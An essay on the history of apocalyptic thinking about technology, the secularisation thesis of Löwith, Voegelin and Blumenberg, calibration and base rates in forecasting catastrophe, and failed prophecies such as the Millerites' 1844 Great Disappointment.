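# Apocalyptic thinking about technology, and epistemic humility in forecasting catastrophe

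## Apocalypse, existential risk and calibration

Apocalyptic thinking about technology is the expectation that some human invention will end civilisation or the human species. Over the past century people have expected this of the bomber aircraft, the nuclear bomb, industrial growth, computers that stored the year as two digits, and artificial intelligence (AI). None of these has ended civilisation so far, but nuclear weapons still exist and AI is still developing, so the expectations about those two could still prove correct.

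Scholars disagree about why the expectation of apocalypse keeps returning. The German philosophers Karl Löwith and Hans Blumenberg, for instance, disagreed about whether modern ideas about the direction of history are Christian ideas with God removed. People who study catastrophes professionally mostly ask how probable a given catastrophe is. They use the term "existential risk" for a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential. Both groups use the word "apocalypse", which originally meant "revelation" rather than extinction or disaster.

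### The plot of an apocalypse

The word "apocalypse" comes from the Greek *apokalypsis*, meaning "revelation" or "unveiling". According to Bible Odyssey's *What Is an Apocalypse?*, a working group of scholars in the late 1970s defined the apocalypse as a literary genre of stories in which otherworldly beings reveal to humans what the supernatural world is like and what will happen at the end. The two biblical books that best fit this definition, Daniel and Revelation, share a recognisable plot.

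Daniel dreams of four beasts that rise out of the sea. The fourth has iron teeth and ten horns, and a smaller horn sprouts among them, with human eyes and a mouth that speaks arrogantly. A heavenly court then sits, the fourth beast dies and burns, and a figure "like a son of man" receives a kingdom that will never end. Daniel cannot make sense of the dream and asks a bystander in it, who explains that the beasts stand for kings. The notes to *Daniel, Chapter 7*, published by the United States Conference of Catholic Bishops (USCCB), match the beasts to the Babylonian, Median, Persian and Greek empires. They identify the small horn as Antiochus IV Epiphanes, a Greek Seleucid king who ruled from 175 to 164 BC, persecuted the Jews and disrupted worship in the Temple.

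Daniel 12 predicts distress worse than any before it. Everyone whose name is written in a book will escape, and many of the dead will wake, some to everlasting life and others to disgrace. Daniel must keep the message secret until the end time, and only "those with insight" will understand it. The chapter gives two dates, 1,290 days after the abolition of the daily sacrifice and, in the next verse, 1,335 days. According to the notes to USCCB's *Daniel, Chapter 12*, the author most probably added the second date after the first had passed, which would make revising a missed date about as old as biblical apocalypse.

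Revelation reworks this material against Rome. The introduction in USCCB's *The Book of Revelation* dates the book to near the end of the emperor Domitian's reign (AD 81–96) and identifies its author as a certain John, an exile on the island of Patmos. Plagues strike the earth, and Babylon, which stands for Rome, falls. Christ and the resurrected martyrs reign for a thousand years. The word millenarianism comes from this passage and now means the expectation that this world will soon be completely transformed into a perfect one. Washington State University's *The Last Judgment* reprints the scene in which the dead then stand before a white throne and are judged for what they did. Anyone whose name is missing from the book of life goes into a lake of fire. A new heaven and a new earth follow, in which "death will be no more".

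The apocalyptic plot, stripped of imagery such as the beasts, begins with a crisis in the present order, whose meaning a few people learn. Good and evil powers then fight a last battle, judgement separates the righteous from the wicked, and a renewed world begins.

Modern usage of "apocalypse" kept the crisis and dropped most of the rest, including the angel who explains the vision and the new Jerusalem. CenSAMM's *Apocalypticism* (2021), an entry in a scholarly dictionary of apocalyptic movements, cites an American magazine of 1940 that described Washington as preoccupied with "the threat of apocalypse across the Atlantic". Scholars of religion have also had to account for catastrophes that people can prevent. CenSAMM's *Millenarianism, Millennialism, Chiliasm, and Millenarism* (2021), drawing on the work of Catherine Wessinger, distinguishes catastrophic millennialism, in which the old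 order must perish before a better one can come, from avertive millennialism, in which the right human response can stop the disaster. Most warnings about technology are avertive in this sense, since the people who issue them want somebody to act.

### Why extinction is a different idea

After extinction, no people remain to face judgement or enter a renewed world. In *How Humanity Came to Contemplate Its Possible Extinction*, the historian of ideas Moynihan (2020) argues that ancient mythmakers never imagined a physical universe that would carry on, unaffected, after the last human had died. Salon's *We’re all gonna die!* (2023) describes the Christian apocalypse as transformation rather than termination. Believers expected terrible events at the end of time, but they also expected humanity to continue afterwards in heaven or hell.

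The Greek philosopher Xenophanes, born around 570 BC, knew of marine fossils on dry land and concluded that the earth alternates between wet phases, which kill every human being, and dry phases, which bring humans back. Salon calls this extinction in the weak sense, because it is temporary. People now use the word in the strong sense, to mean permanent extinction. Moynihan finds the first proper depiction of permanent human extinction in Mary Shelley's novel *The Last Man* (1826), in which a pandemic kills humanity while the rest of nature carries on. The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term "existential risk" in 2002.

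The difference affects what a believer can reasonably want. An early Christian could pray for the end to come soon. A few writers have also welcomed extinction, starting with the Marquis de Sade according to Moynihan, but they could not expect to benefit from it.

Many predictions about technology describe neither an apocalypse in the old sense nor an existential catastrophe. A war that wrecks every large city and leaves scattered survivors is not an apocalypse in the old sense, because it redeems nobody, and it is not extinction. It is an existential catastrophe only if the survivors and their descendants never recover. "The end of the world" can refer to any of these outcomes, and predicting each one requires very different evidence.

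### Origin, function and truth

Scholars can ask where a belief in coming doom came from, what it does for the people who hold it, and whether it is true. Revelation shows that these questions are separate. Its imagery came largely from Ezekiel, Zechariah and Daniel. According to the USCCB, it served as resistance literature, urging Christians under persecution to stand firm and promising them that their suffering had a purpose. Studying its sources or Roman persecution cannot determine whether Christ will return to judge the dead.

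The social function of a belief is an especially poor guide to its truth, because the same kind of belief serves so many purposes. CenSAMM points out that revolutionaries, reactionaries, pacifists and advocates of violence have all found apocalyptic ideas useful. Similarly, a man may worry constantly about his health because he is lonely, and his worry may win him his family's attention, but he could still have a tumour.

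The genetic fallacy is judging whether a claim is true merely by pointing to its source. *Genetic Fallacy* (2018), a chapter in the handbook *Bad Arguments*, classes it as a fallacy of relevance, because the history of a claim can be informative without deciding whether the claim is true. *Why the Genetic Fallacy Is Not a Fallacy* (2021), on the American Philosophical Association's blog, includes the stock example, the complaint that smoking bans are suspect because the Nazis had one. The complaint fails because overwhelming evidence unrelated to the Nazis shows that smoking is harmful.

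The same inference appears in writing about AI. In *The AI Apocalypse*, an essay for the Social Science Research Council, Thelot (2026) sets out a six-step millenarian plot that begins in a soiled world and ends in utopia, and fits predictions about superintelligent machines to it. Thelot infers from the likeness that the warnings should matter less to policymakers and are interesting mainly for the old, buried fears behind them. Thelot partly constructs this likeness, since the pessimists' scenario, as the essay summarizes it, ends with the machine destroying everybody, and the utopia has to be taken from the optimists. Even if the match were perfect, the conclusion about policy would need a further premise, that people hold these fears because of the old story and not because of anything they have learned about AI.

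That premise would matter if somebody could establish it. Philosophers call this kind of reasoning a debunking argument, which EA Forum's *Debunking argument* defines as an appeal to a belief's origin that undermines its justification. Eliezer Yudkowsky, himself a prominent predictor of AI catastrophe, sensibly explains in *The Genetic Fallacy* when an idea's origin matters. The chemist August Kekulé said that the ring structure of benzene came to him in a dream, but the dream no longer matters because experiments have since confirmed the ring. Where no such clear evidence exists, Yudkowsky argues, people need to consider who proposed an idea and whether that person deserves trust.

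A belief's origin is relevant because it can show whether the process behind the belief responds to the facts. A neighbour who announces every morning that it will rain is right on every wet day, but her announcement carries no information because she would have made it anyway. A second neighbour owns a barometer and predicts rain on 80% of wet days and 20% of dry ones. Her prediction is four times as likely on a wet day as on a dry one, so it should raise a listener's probability of rain from 30% to about 63% (odds of 3 to 7 become 12 to 7).

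The first neighbour also shows that discrediting a forecaster is not evidence against the forecast. Once a listener finds out that she always says "rain", he should go back to his original 30%, not drop to zero, since she has given him no reason to expect sunshine. Similarly, if people would fear AI whatever its abilities, the spread of that fear would not be evidence of danger, but any technical argument for the danger would still need an answer on its merits. The same test applies to reassurance, for example from an executive who would call the product safe whether or not it was.

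### Probabilities and how to score them

Claims about the future are seldom certain, so we have to ask how probable they are. Ordinary language expresses probability badly, and experts who use vague phrases can't be shown to be wrong. At a conference panel in June 2026, reported by Harvard Kennedy School (2026), the psychologist Philip Tetlock remarked that experts like phrases such as "a distinct possibility", which can mean anything from a 20% to an 80% chance.

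A credence is the probability that a person assigns to a claim. Someone who thinks rain is 70% likely has a credence of 0.7 in rain. Calibration is the match between such numbers and what happens. If a weather forecaster gives a 10% chance of rain on a hundred different days, and it rains on about ten of them, she is well calibrated at that level. Rain on any one of those days doesn't show that she is poorly calibrated. Tetlock names a second property of good forecasting, resolution, which is the ability to distinguish cases where the event will happen from cases where it won't. A forecaster who gives the yearly average chance of rain every morning may be perfectly calibrated, but her forecasts don't help anyone tell wet days from dry ones.

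A base rate is how often something has happened among comparable cases. If a commuter's train has been late on one morning in five, the base rate of lateness is 20%. The cases she treats as comparable are the reference class, which she has to choose. The same train may have been late on half of snowy mornings, so if it snowed last night, 50% is a better starting point than 20%. The choice is usually easy for trains but harder for a new technology, where it can determine the answer. A forecaster can group AI with inventions that people wrongly expected to end civilisation and also, some would say, with cases in which a more capable competitor displaced a weaker one.

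Starting from a base rate means taking the outside view, while the inside view is based on the mechanism and details of the particular case. A couple planning a new kitchen may take the inside view, adding up the builder's tasks and arriving at six weeks. If their friends' kitchens all took about ten weeks, the outside view gives an estimate of ten. That estimate includes delays that nobody thought to put in the plan, but it ignores real differences in the current case, such as a builder who has already finished the plumbing.

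Forecasters measure their accuracy with the Brier score, named after the meteorologist Glenn Brier. For one yes/no question it is

(forecast − outcome)²

where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower is better. A forecast of 10% scores (0.1 − 1)² = 0.81 if the event happens and (0.1 − 0)² = 0.01 if it does not. Someone who says 50% scores 0.25 either way.

Because the error is squared, a forecaster gets her best (lowest) expected score by stating what she believes. If the true probability of an event is *p* and she says *f*, her expected score is *p*(1 − *p*) + (*f* − *p*)². She cannot influence the first term, and the second is smallest when *f* equals *p*. If the true probability is 10%, saying 10% gives an expected score of 0.09. Saying 0% to look confident gives 0.10, and saying 30% to be on the safe side gives 0.13.

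The score is much less useful for rare disasters. If no catastrophe occurs, a forecast of 1% scores 0.0001 and a forecast of 0.1% scores 0.000001. Both scores are nearly perfect, so it would take a very long series of questions to tell which forecaster was better, although a tenfold difference in the risk of extinction ought to matter a great deal to a government. Nobody would be left to score a correct forecast of extinction, a problem that the organisers of a 2022 forecasting tournament on such risks had to work around.

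### What humility means

Writers who call for epistemic humility about catastrophe can mean different things. Some mean wide uncertainty, which is refusing to commit to a narrow range, or to any number at all, because the future is hard to know. Others mean deferring to people who know more. Here the phrase means calibrated humility, which is holding credences no more extreme, in either direction, than the evidence and one's own record justify.

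Modesty, deference to experts and calibration can conflict. A person who answers "fifty-fifty" to every question about disaster sounds modest, but if only one in twenty of those disasters happens, he has greatly overestimated the risk. Deference works when the experts are calibrated and agree with one another. When they disagree, the layperson has to decide whom to follow, and when they are overconfident, he adopts their overconfidence along with their knowledge.

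Calibration also shows that a low estimate is not automatically a modest one. Someone who puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in ten thousand is 99.99% confident that it will not happen. That confidence may be right, as it is for many imaginable disasters, but it is a strong claim and needs evidence just as a prediction of doom does.

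## The argument that secularisation produced technological doom

The best-known theory of the origin of modern predictions of doom is that they are Christian predictions with God removed. Griffioen (2020), in *Contested Modernity*, notes that people apply the formula "x is a secularised y" widely, and gives the example of a Dutch populist leader who dismissed concern about the climate as a secularised belief in the Flood. The scholars who made the formula famous were mainly trying to explain hope, particularly the modern belief in progress.

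### Progress as secularised eschatology

Karl Löwith argued that the idea of progress depends on eschatology, or belief about the end of history and what follows it. He made this argument in *The Theological Implications of the Philosophy of History*, a short paper announcing his 1949 book *Meaning in History*.

Löwith contrasts this idea with that of the ancient Greeks, who admired the regular order of the heavens and saw history as a similar pattern of growth and decay. The historian Polybius came closest to the modern view, since he described events as leading up to Rome's domination of the world, but even he thought that constitutions change, disappear and return in a natural cycle. According to Löwith, the Greeks did not ask what history as a whole was for, whereas the Hebrew prophets and the Christians did because they believed God was directing events towards salvation.

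Löwith dates the modern change to the period between 1681, when the French bishop Bossuet published a world history governed by divine providence, and 1756, when Voltaire published what became a refutation of it. Voltaire began with Charlemagne, where Bossuet had stopped, and replaced God's will with human will and reason. Löwith argues that Voltaire still assumed history was moving towards a future fulfilment. A series of wars and inventions has a direction only if somebody supposes a goal for it, and Europeans had learned from the Bible to suppose one. Löwith concluded that modern believers in progress are "still Jews and Christians, however little we may think of ourselves in those terms".

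Löwith has good evidence that secular writers engaged with Christian accounts of history, since Voltaire wrote with Bossuet's book constantly in mind. But a writer can argue with a book without inheriting its assumptions, and other causes were at work in the same decades. *Trapped in Emptiness* (Fenwick, 1950), a review of Löwith's book for a Trotskyist journal, attributed the first theories of progress to the changes that early capitalism brought about. The two explanations are compatible. Growing trade and industry could explain why Europeans began to expect improvement when they did, and Christianity could explain why they turned that expectation into a single story about all of humanity.

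### Bringing the end of history into the world

The political philosopher Eric Voegelin told a longer story, beginning with the first Christians, who expected Christ to return soon and set up his kingdom. When he did not, the Church had to explain what it was for. In *The New Science of Politics*, Voegelin (1952) credits Augustine with the solution that lasted through the Middle Ages. He writes that Augustine dismissed the literal belief in a thousand-year kingdom as "ridiculous fables" and taught that Christ was already reigning through the Church and would do so until the Last Judgment. Augustine saw political history as growing old, with no goal of its own.

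Joachim of Flora, a twelfth-century Italian abbot, broke with this view. He divided history into an age of the Father, an age of the Son and a coming age of the Spirit, in which people would live as perfectly as monks and no longer need the Church's sacraments. He expected the leader of the third age to appear by 1260. Voegelin claims that modern societies still understand themselves through Joachim's scheme. He finds the three ages in the division of history into ancient, medieval and modern, in Marx's sequence of primitive communism, class society and final communism, and in the Nazis' Third Reich.

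Voegelin calls this change "immanentisation", which means moving a fulfilment that Christians expected beyond the world into the world's own future. In the first phase, Joachim placed his third age within history, but the Spirit still had to enter from outside to bring it about. By the eighteenth century, believers in progress expected people to reach the goal by themselves, and Voegelin reserves the word "secularisation" for this second phase. He considers the whole project a mistake because history extends into an unknown future, so nobody can observe its whole course. He suggests that people made this mistake because Christian faith offers very little certainty and they wanted more.

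Voegelin's objection applies to anybody who claims to know how human history must end, including a prophet of doom, but not to someone who estimates the chance of a nuclear war in the next decade, since that requires no view about the meaning of history. His historical argument is weaker. People divide all kinds of things into three, so a three-part scheme in Hegel or Comte is weak evidence that either got it from Joachim.

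Löwith's *Meaning in History* also gives medieval heresy a role. He describes how the followers of St Francis came to expect a new "Eternal Gospel", and how this led "by many detours and perversions" to the belief that history itself would produce the final fulfilment. These detours make the line of descent hard to prove, because other influences could have entered at each one.

The historian David Noble applied this kind of argument to machines in *The Religion of Technology* (1997). Noble argued that some medieval Christians began to see the useful arts as a way to recover the perfection Adam lost in the Fall, and that the same hope later inspired scientists and engineers. One of his best examples is Francis Bacon, the English philosopher and advocate of experimental science. Bacon ended his *Novum Organum* (1620) by saying that the Fall cost humanity its innocence and its dominion over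 nature, and that religion could partly repair the first loss and the arts and sciences the second. The book's title page carries a line from Daniel 12 about the increase of knowledge in the last days.

Noble traced this hope through twentieth-century work on nuclear weapons, spaceflight, genetic engineering and artificial intelligence, and Robert Geraci later wrote a fuller religious interpretation of AI. Noble's examples show that some important technologists had religious hopes for their work, but they cannot show how much those hopes mattered. Engineers also work for money, for governments at war and out of curiosity, and a collection of devout engineers leaves out those who were not devout.

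### The missing step from hope to doom

Löwith describes the Christian end of history as both *finis* and *telos*, a stopping point and a goal. Believers in progress discard God but keep the goal, while someone who expects a nuclear war to kill everybody keeps only the stopping point. A scholar who traces modern ideas of doom to Christianity therefore has to explain why people kept the catastrophe and gave up the redemption, and Löwith's argument does not explain this.

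The timing is a further problem for the argument. Wojcik (1997), in *Secular Apocalyptic Themes in the Nuclear Era*, observes that nineteenth- and early twentieth-century visions of worldly destruction were usually optimistic and treated the destruction as the beginning of a transformation. If secular writers kept this optimism for a hundred years, the removal of God cannot be what ended it. The more likely causes are the First World War, after which, on one view, technological doom first became popular, and then nuclear weapons. If those were the main causes, people were reacting to weapons they could see, and the Christian inheritance mainly explains the language they used.

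Voegelin comes closer to a theory of doom. He argues that a civilisation can advance and decline at the same time, because people who devote all their energy to building a paradise on earth neglect the life of the spirit, which he regards as the source of social order. The danger grows with the progress. But the dangers he has in mind are spiritual death and political murder, and his argument gives no reason to expect that a machine will kill everyone. Noble also thought that the hope of salvation made technologists careless about ordinary human needs. If he was right, that is a reason to take warnings about technology more seriously, because the people in charge may not be paying attention to the risks.

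It is also unclear whether a prediction of collapse needs a biblical origin. Löwith himself recounts how the Roman general Scipio, after destroying Carthage, remarked that Rome would one day suffer the same fate. The Greek historian Polybius, who had no idea of a last judgement, admired the remark. He believed that all cities and nations must come to an end, and that a historian could usually tell how far a state had declined, even if he misjudged how long the rest of the decline would take.

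Mascareño (2024), in *Contemporary visions of the next apocalypse*, traces stories about climate change and AI to Greco-Roman sources as well as Jewish and Christian ones. In these stories, catastrophe is coming but people can still avoid it by acting now. He argues that this helps to mobilise the public and justify spending, but he also warns that the stories oversimplify complicated causes. None of these claims about what the stories do depends on where the stories came from.

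### Blumenberg's reply

In 1962 Hans Blumenberg, then little known, challenged the whole idea of secularisation at a national philosophy conference. According to Trierweiler's *Hans Blumenberg, Arbeit am Mythos*, the idea had become increasingly entrenched since Löwith's book. Blumenberg developed his reply in *The Legitimacy of the Modern Age* (1966).

Blumenberg began with the word "secularisation", which was once a legal term for the transfer of church property into worldly hands. A scholar who calls progress "secularised eschatology" therefore suggests that modern people wrongfully took the idea from Christianity, and VoegelinView quotes Blumenberg's description of secularisation as a "category of historical injustice". To prove this charge, the scholar would have to identify the property, show that Christianity was its rightful owner, and show that somebody else took it. Blumenberg did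 not think that Löwith had done this for progress.

Blumenberg argued that progress and the Christian end of the world are different kinds of idea. In Christian eschatology, an event from outside history ends it, whereas a believer in progress extends something already happening, such as the growth of knowledge, into the future. Blumenberg added that by the time the idea of progress appeared, Christians looked to the end with more fear than hope. Around AD 200 the Christian writer Tertullian reported that Christians prayed for the end to be delayed, and people do not easily turn something they dread into a theory of steady improvement. This second objection weakens Löwith's account of hope, but it would make it easier to believe that modern ideas of doom came from Christianity, since Blumenberg says Christianity had fear to pass on.

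Blumenberg called his own explanation "reoccupation". On his account, the idea of progress began with limited claims about particular fields, made by people who had evidence for them. Astronomers found that comparing their observations with records from centuries earlier taught them things no one could learn in a single lifetime, so knowledge could grow from one generation to the next. In the late seventeenth century, French writers argued over whether modern authors could equal or surpass the ancients.

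Christianity, meanwhile, had taught Europeans to ask what history as a whole was for. When many of them stopped believing the Christian answer, they kept asking the question, and philosophers felt obliged to supply a new answer. They used progress, stretching it from a claim about astronomy or literature into a claim about the destiny of humanity that the evidence could not support. The new idea "reoccupied" the position of the old one. The inherited question shaped how philosophers used the idea of progress, but the idea itself did not come from Christianity. Löwith describes one case that fits this pattern well. The French anarchist Proudhon openly wanted humanity to take God's place and belief in progress to replace faith in providence.

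Blumenberg's explanation of progress can be extended to doom. Physicists and engineers make limited claims about what a weapon or a gas can do. Other people then exaggerate them when they use them to answer the old question of how everything will end. On this view, an exaggerated forecast of apocalypse may contain a smaller claim that is sound, and the sensible response is to separate that claim from the exaggeration.

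Löwith still has defenders. Detlaf, in *Karl Löwith's secularization thesis in the light of Hans Blumenberg's critique*, uses Joachim, whose third age takes place inside history, to argue that progress can derive from eschatology. But Voegelin points out that the Spirit must still enter history from outside, so Joachim is only a partial counterexample, halfway between eschatology and progress. Griffioen complains that commentators tend to read Löwith through Blumenberg's criticism and so assume that Blumenberg refuted him. He traces the dispute to a deeper disagreement, in which Blumenberg centres his philosophy on human beings and Löwith eventually centres his on the natural cosmos.

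### How extinction became thinkable

Thomas Moynihan, in *X-Risk* (2020), and the philosopher Émile Torres, in *Human Extinction* (2023), reverse the secularisation thesis. They argue that Christianity, together with older ideas about an orderly universe, prevented people from imagining human extinction until those beliefs weakened.

Moynihan emphasises the principle of plenitude, the assumption that nature produces everything that can exist and so leaves no permanent gaps. Someone who believes this can imagine a disaster that kills everybody on earth without imagining the end of humanity. The Roman poet Lucretius expected our world to collapse one day, but he thought the universe contained other worlds with other races of men.

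A related belief made it hard to accept that any species could go extinct. In the 1780s, Thomas Jefferson wrote in *Notes on the State of Virginia* that nature had never allowed any kind of animal to die out. He listed the mammoth among America's living animals, although he had seen only its bones. In 1796 the French anatomist Georges Cuvier compared fossil and living elephants and concluded that the mammoth was a separate species that no longer existed. Naturalists gradually accepted that species can go extinct.

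Torres identifies two religious beliefs as further obstacles to taking human extinction seriously. Many Christians believed that humans have immortal souls, and that God's plan for the world includes humanity until the end. Losing these beliefs was not enough to make people fear extinction, because someone also had to describe how it could happen. In 1852 the physicist William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, argued from the dissipation of energy that the earth must eventually become unfit for human life. Torres treats this as a turning point, after which educated people had a scientific reason to think that humanity would not last for ever. After nuclear weapons appeared, they also had reason to think it might end soon.

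Two novels show this change. In 1805 the former priest Jean-Baptiste Cousin de Grainville published *Le Dernier Homme* ("The Last Man"), about the last fertile couple on an exhausted earth. God sends Adam to persuade the man not to have children, and when the couple part, the dead rise from their graves. Humanity ends in the novel, but as part of a Christian plan.

The plague in Mary Shelley's *The Last Man* (1826) strikes in the late twenty-first century and serves no divine plan. Her narrator, the only survivor he knows of, sails away from Rome with a dog and a few books, and nobody rises from the dead. Shelley knew the religious tradition. She presents the story as a prophecy that she pieced together from leaves in the Sibyl's cave near Naples, and she includes a fraudulent preacher in Paris who promises his followers that God will protect them from the plague, but it kills them too.

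Moynihan and Torres's dates are well supported, but "unthinkable" is a strong word. The claim rests partly on the lack of known early texts describing permanent extinction, so finding even one would weaken it. Their explanation also involves more than Christianity, since Jefferson was not an orthodox Christian and still believed that nature preserved every species.

If this history is right, the confidence that humanity will always somehow survive is just as likely to be left over from Christianity as predictions of extinction are. A critic who dismisses those predictions as leftover Christianity assumes that doubt is the secular position, but the same argument can be used against that doubt.

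### Resemblance and influence

The political theorist Ben Jones thinks that scholars find secular versions of the apocalypse far too easily. In *The Hazards of Studying Secular Apocalyptic Thought*, a chapter of his book *Apocalypse without God*, Jones (2022) reconstructs their usual reasoning. They reason that a text influenced by a religious tradition will contain similar images, so a text that contains such images must have been influenced by the tradition. The conclusion does not follow, just as a wet driveway does not prove that it rained, since a sprinkler could also have wet it.

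Jones's best example is President George W. Bush's speech announcing military strikes on Afghanistan in October 2001. Bush warned that terrorists might "burrow deeper into caves". The scholars Bruce Lincoln and Alison McQueen heard an allusion to Revelation 6, in which the kings and the rich hide in caves from the wrath of God. Jones's simpler explanation is that Bush mentioned caves because his enemies were hiding in them. He makes a similar case about Thomas Hobbes, whose violent "state of nature" McQueen reads as a secular apocalypse. The sources Hobbes named were reports about American peoples, the early history of Germany and the story of Cain and Abel.

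Resemblance can still count as evidence if it is specific enough. Suppose, with invented figures, that a great catastrophe appears in 90% of the texts that Revelation influenced and in 60% of comparable texts that it didn't. A reader who was 30% confident that Revelation influenced a text should become only about 39% confident on finding a catastrophe in it. But if a kingdom lasting exactly a thousand years appears in 10% of the influenced texts and 0.1% of the others, finding that detail instead should make the reader about 98% confident. Most comparisons between technological doom and the Bible depend on general features such as disaster, urgency and a small group who saw it coming, which would appear in a warning about any real disaster.

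Jones proposes a stricter rule, that scholars should claim influence only where a secular writer explicitly mentions religious apocalyptic texts, figures or concepts and finds something attractive in them. Friedrich Engels meets this standard because he praised the Reformation preacher Thomas Müntzer and interpreted Müntzer's kingdom of God as a communist ideal. Jones accepts that his rule will miss some real influence, since people absorb ideas without acknowledging them. In such cases, he says, we can note the likeness but cannot know whether influence produced it.

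The rule also discourages using "apocalyptic" as an insult. Jones takes this worry from Blumenberg and from the political theorist Judith Shklar, who objected in 1965 that communists had never promised anyone eternal salvation. His main example of the abuse is the philosopher John Gray, who finds apocalyptic religion behind the Jacobins, the Bolsheviks, the Nazis and the supporters of the Iraq War. Jones remarks that Gray seems ready to see its influence in everything he dislikes in politics.

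### What would tell the accounts apart

The historians rarely state their theories as predictions, but each theory implies some.

| Account | Documented borrowing | Date of first appearance | Differences between cultures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inheritance: Löwith, Voegelin and Noble, extended to doom | Writers who predict doom cite Christian sources or keep details that their subject does not require | Not long after thinkers secularised providence in the eighteenth century | Societies with little Christian influence have few such fears, or import them |
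| Reoccupation: Blumenberg, extended to doom | Writers ask the old question but answer it with new material | Specialists make limited claims first, and others enlarge them later | Fears take a different form where people inherited a different question |
| Lost providence: Moynihan and Torres | Writers drop or reject the Christian ending | No permanent extinction in literature until trust in a protective order weakens | Any society can reach the idea once it accepts that species die out and that nothing protects humanity |

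There is strong evidence that hopeful visions of the future borrowed from religion. Bacon and Engels both meet Jones's standard for borrowing, and neither was predicting a catastrophe. The evidence is mixed for visions of doom. Grainville wrote an explicitly Christian ending, while Shelley used the imagery of prophecy but gave her characters no rescue. Her novel fits the view that writers kept the imagery of the apocalypse but dropped its religious content.

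The dates support Moynihan and Torres on extinction. Shelley's novel appeared thirty years after Cuvier's paper on elephants, and scientific arguments for the end of humanity came later still. Some early examples of technological doom also have no obvious source in scripture. In 1862, during the American Civil War, Henry Adams wrote to his brother that science might one day let "the human race commit suicide by blowing up the world". He was thinking about how quickly weapons were improving. A private letter is weak evidence of public opinion, but this one shows that a person could reach the idea by extrapolating, which is how Blumenberg says believers in progress reach theirs.

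Comparing cultures should be the most informative test, but it is the hardest to carry out because by 1945 every industrial society had been in contact with European ideas for generations. If Japanese writers imagined nuclear apocalypse after the war, either Western influence or Hiroshima could explain it. A better test would compare people in one country who understand a technology equally well but grew up in different religions. The inheritance theory would gain support if those from Christian families gave much higher probabilities of catastrophe, and lose support if the probabilities depended on technical knowledge and hardly at all on upbringing.

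### The word in the newspapers

In The Conversation's *How ‘apocalypse’ became a secular as well as religious idea*, the political scientist Erik Bleich and the classicist Christopher Star describe searching three American newspapers, the *Washington Post*, the *New York Times* and the *Wall Street Journal*, for every article from 1980 to 2023 that used the word "apocalyptic" or "apocalypse". They filtered out articles centred on religion or entertainment. Of the rest, 9,380 mentioned nuclear war, disease, climate change or AI.

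Nuclear war dominated newspaper articles about the apocalypse until the end of the Cold War. In the 1990s climate and disease both overtook it, in roughly equal measure, and in the 2000s and especially the 2010s newspapers concentrated on the environment. With the arrival of COVID-19, newspapers published almost three times as many articles linking disease to the apocalypse in the first four years of the 2020s as in all of the 2010s. AI was nearly absent until 2015, but in 2023, for the first time, it appeared in more of these articles than nuclear war did.

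The researchers chose the four dangers in advance, so the figure of 9,380 omits articles about other fears, such as an asteroid or a computer failure. An article that mentions both AI and the apocalypse may also be mocking the connection. Even so, the changes follow events closely. Journalists wrote about disease during a pandemic and about AI after a series of technical advances, which suggests that the fears respond at least somewhat to the world. A believer in inheritance can reply that journalists applied the same old word to each new danger. The counts cannot settle this because they don't show why journalists chose the word.

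Bleich and Star also question whether the religious meaning has faded at all. They cite a December 2022 Pew survey in which 39% of the Americans polled believed they were living in the end times. In the United States, at least, the secular apocalypse has grown up alongside the religious one rather than replacing it.

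## When the date passes: the Millerites in 1844 and Dorothy Martin's group in 1954

Many Americans believe they are living in the end times, a belief that doesn't require a specific date. The followers of William Miller in the 1840s and of Dorothy Martin in 1954 did commit to one, and scholars have used both groups to argue about what believers do when the date passes.

### Miller's calculation

Miller was a farmer and Baptist lay preacher in New York State. According to Christian History Institute's *American Adventism*, he gave up deism for Christianity in 1816 and was convinced after two years of study that he understood the Bible. He relied above all on Daniel 8:14, in which a heavenly being tells Daniel that the sanctuary will be cleansed after 2,300 days. According to Christianity Today, Miller took each day to mean a year and the cleansing to mean the end of evil on earth. He counted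 from 457 BC, the year he believed the Persian king Artaxerxes I had ordered the rebuilding of Jerusalem. Subtracting 457 from 2,300 gave him 1843.

That subtraction is off by one because the calendar has no year zero. It is 456 years from a day in 457 BC to the same day in 1 BC, and one more year to that day in AD 1. The remaining 1,843 years end in 1844.

The Millerites also had to decide when a biblical year ends. Miller first expected Christ to return before 21 March 1844. When that day passed, his followers turned to the calendar of the Karaite Jews, who began the year when the barley ripened in Judea. According to an Adventist history on EGW Writings, the year 1843 lasted until 17 April 1844 in this calendar. Some Millerites had already tried dates based on the 1,335 days, the revised figure in Daniel 12. In August 1844 the preacher Samuel Snow settled on 22 October, the Day of Atonement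 in the Karaite calendar.

Each correction was reasonable as arithmetic or calendar-keeping, but the starting year and the rule that a day means a year had no comparable support. If Miller had counted from 538 BC, when Cyrus of Persia let the Jewish exiles go home, the same method would have predicted the end of the world for 1763.

### After the Great Disappointment

On 22 October 1844, thousands of people went to meetinghouses and tabernacles to wait for Christ. Many had given away or abandoned their property and some had let their crops go to ruin, according to American Heritage's *The Trumpeter Of Doomsday* (2025), which suggests that they sincerely believed he would come.

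Melton (1985), in *Spiritualization and Reaffirmation*, an article on how religious groups respond to failed prophecy, cites an estimate of 50,000 Millerites and describes what became of them. Miller told his fellow believers, "I confess my error and acknowledge my disappointment." Most of them were not ready to admit as much. Some calculated new dates, including 1854, and the Advent Christian Church grew out of the group that believed in the 1854 date. After each disappointment, fewer people accepted a new date. Others still expected Christ soon but stopped setting dates.

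Hiram Edson, an Adventist leader in Port Gibson, New York, kept the date but reinterpreted the event. He and his group had waited in his barn until midnight. Some went home at dawn, and Edson prayed with the rest before setting out to comfort other Adventists. On the way he thought about the Letter to the Hebrews, which portrays Christ as high priest in a heavenly sanctuary. He concluded that Christ had entered the inner part of that sanctuary on 22 October, and that Miller's only mistake was expecting him to come out. The believers who accepted this became the Seventh-day Adventists, who formally founded their church in 1863 and now number in the millions.

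Miller had predicted a visible event, so anyone could see that it hadn't happened. Edson reinterpreted it as an invisible event, which nobody can check. Melton calls this kind of reinterpretation "spiritualization" and considers it the usual way groups permanently resolve a failed prophecy.

### The flood of 21 December 1954

The psychologists Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter wanted to watch a prophecy fail. Their book *When Prophecy Fails* (1956) is about the followers of Dorothy Martin, a housewife near Chicago whom the psychologists called Mrs Keech. Martin wrote down messages that she believed came from extraterrestrials. According to these messages, a flood would devastate North America on 21 December 1954, and flying saucers would rescue her followers the day before. Her most important follower, the physician Charles Laughead, worked at Michigan State University's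 health centre and sent announcements of the flood to editors. The psychologists and several paid observers joined the group by pretending to believe.

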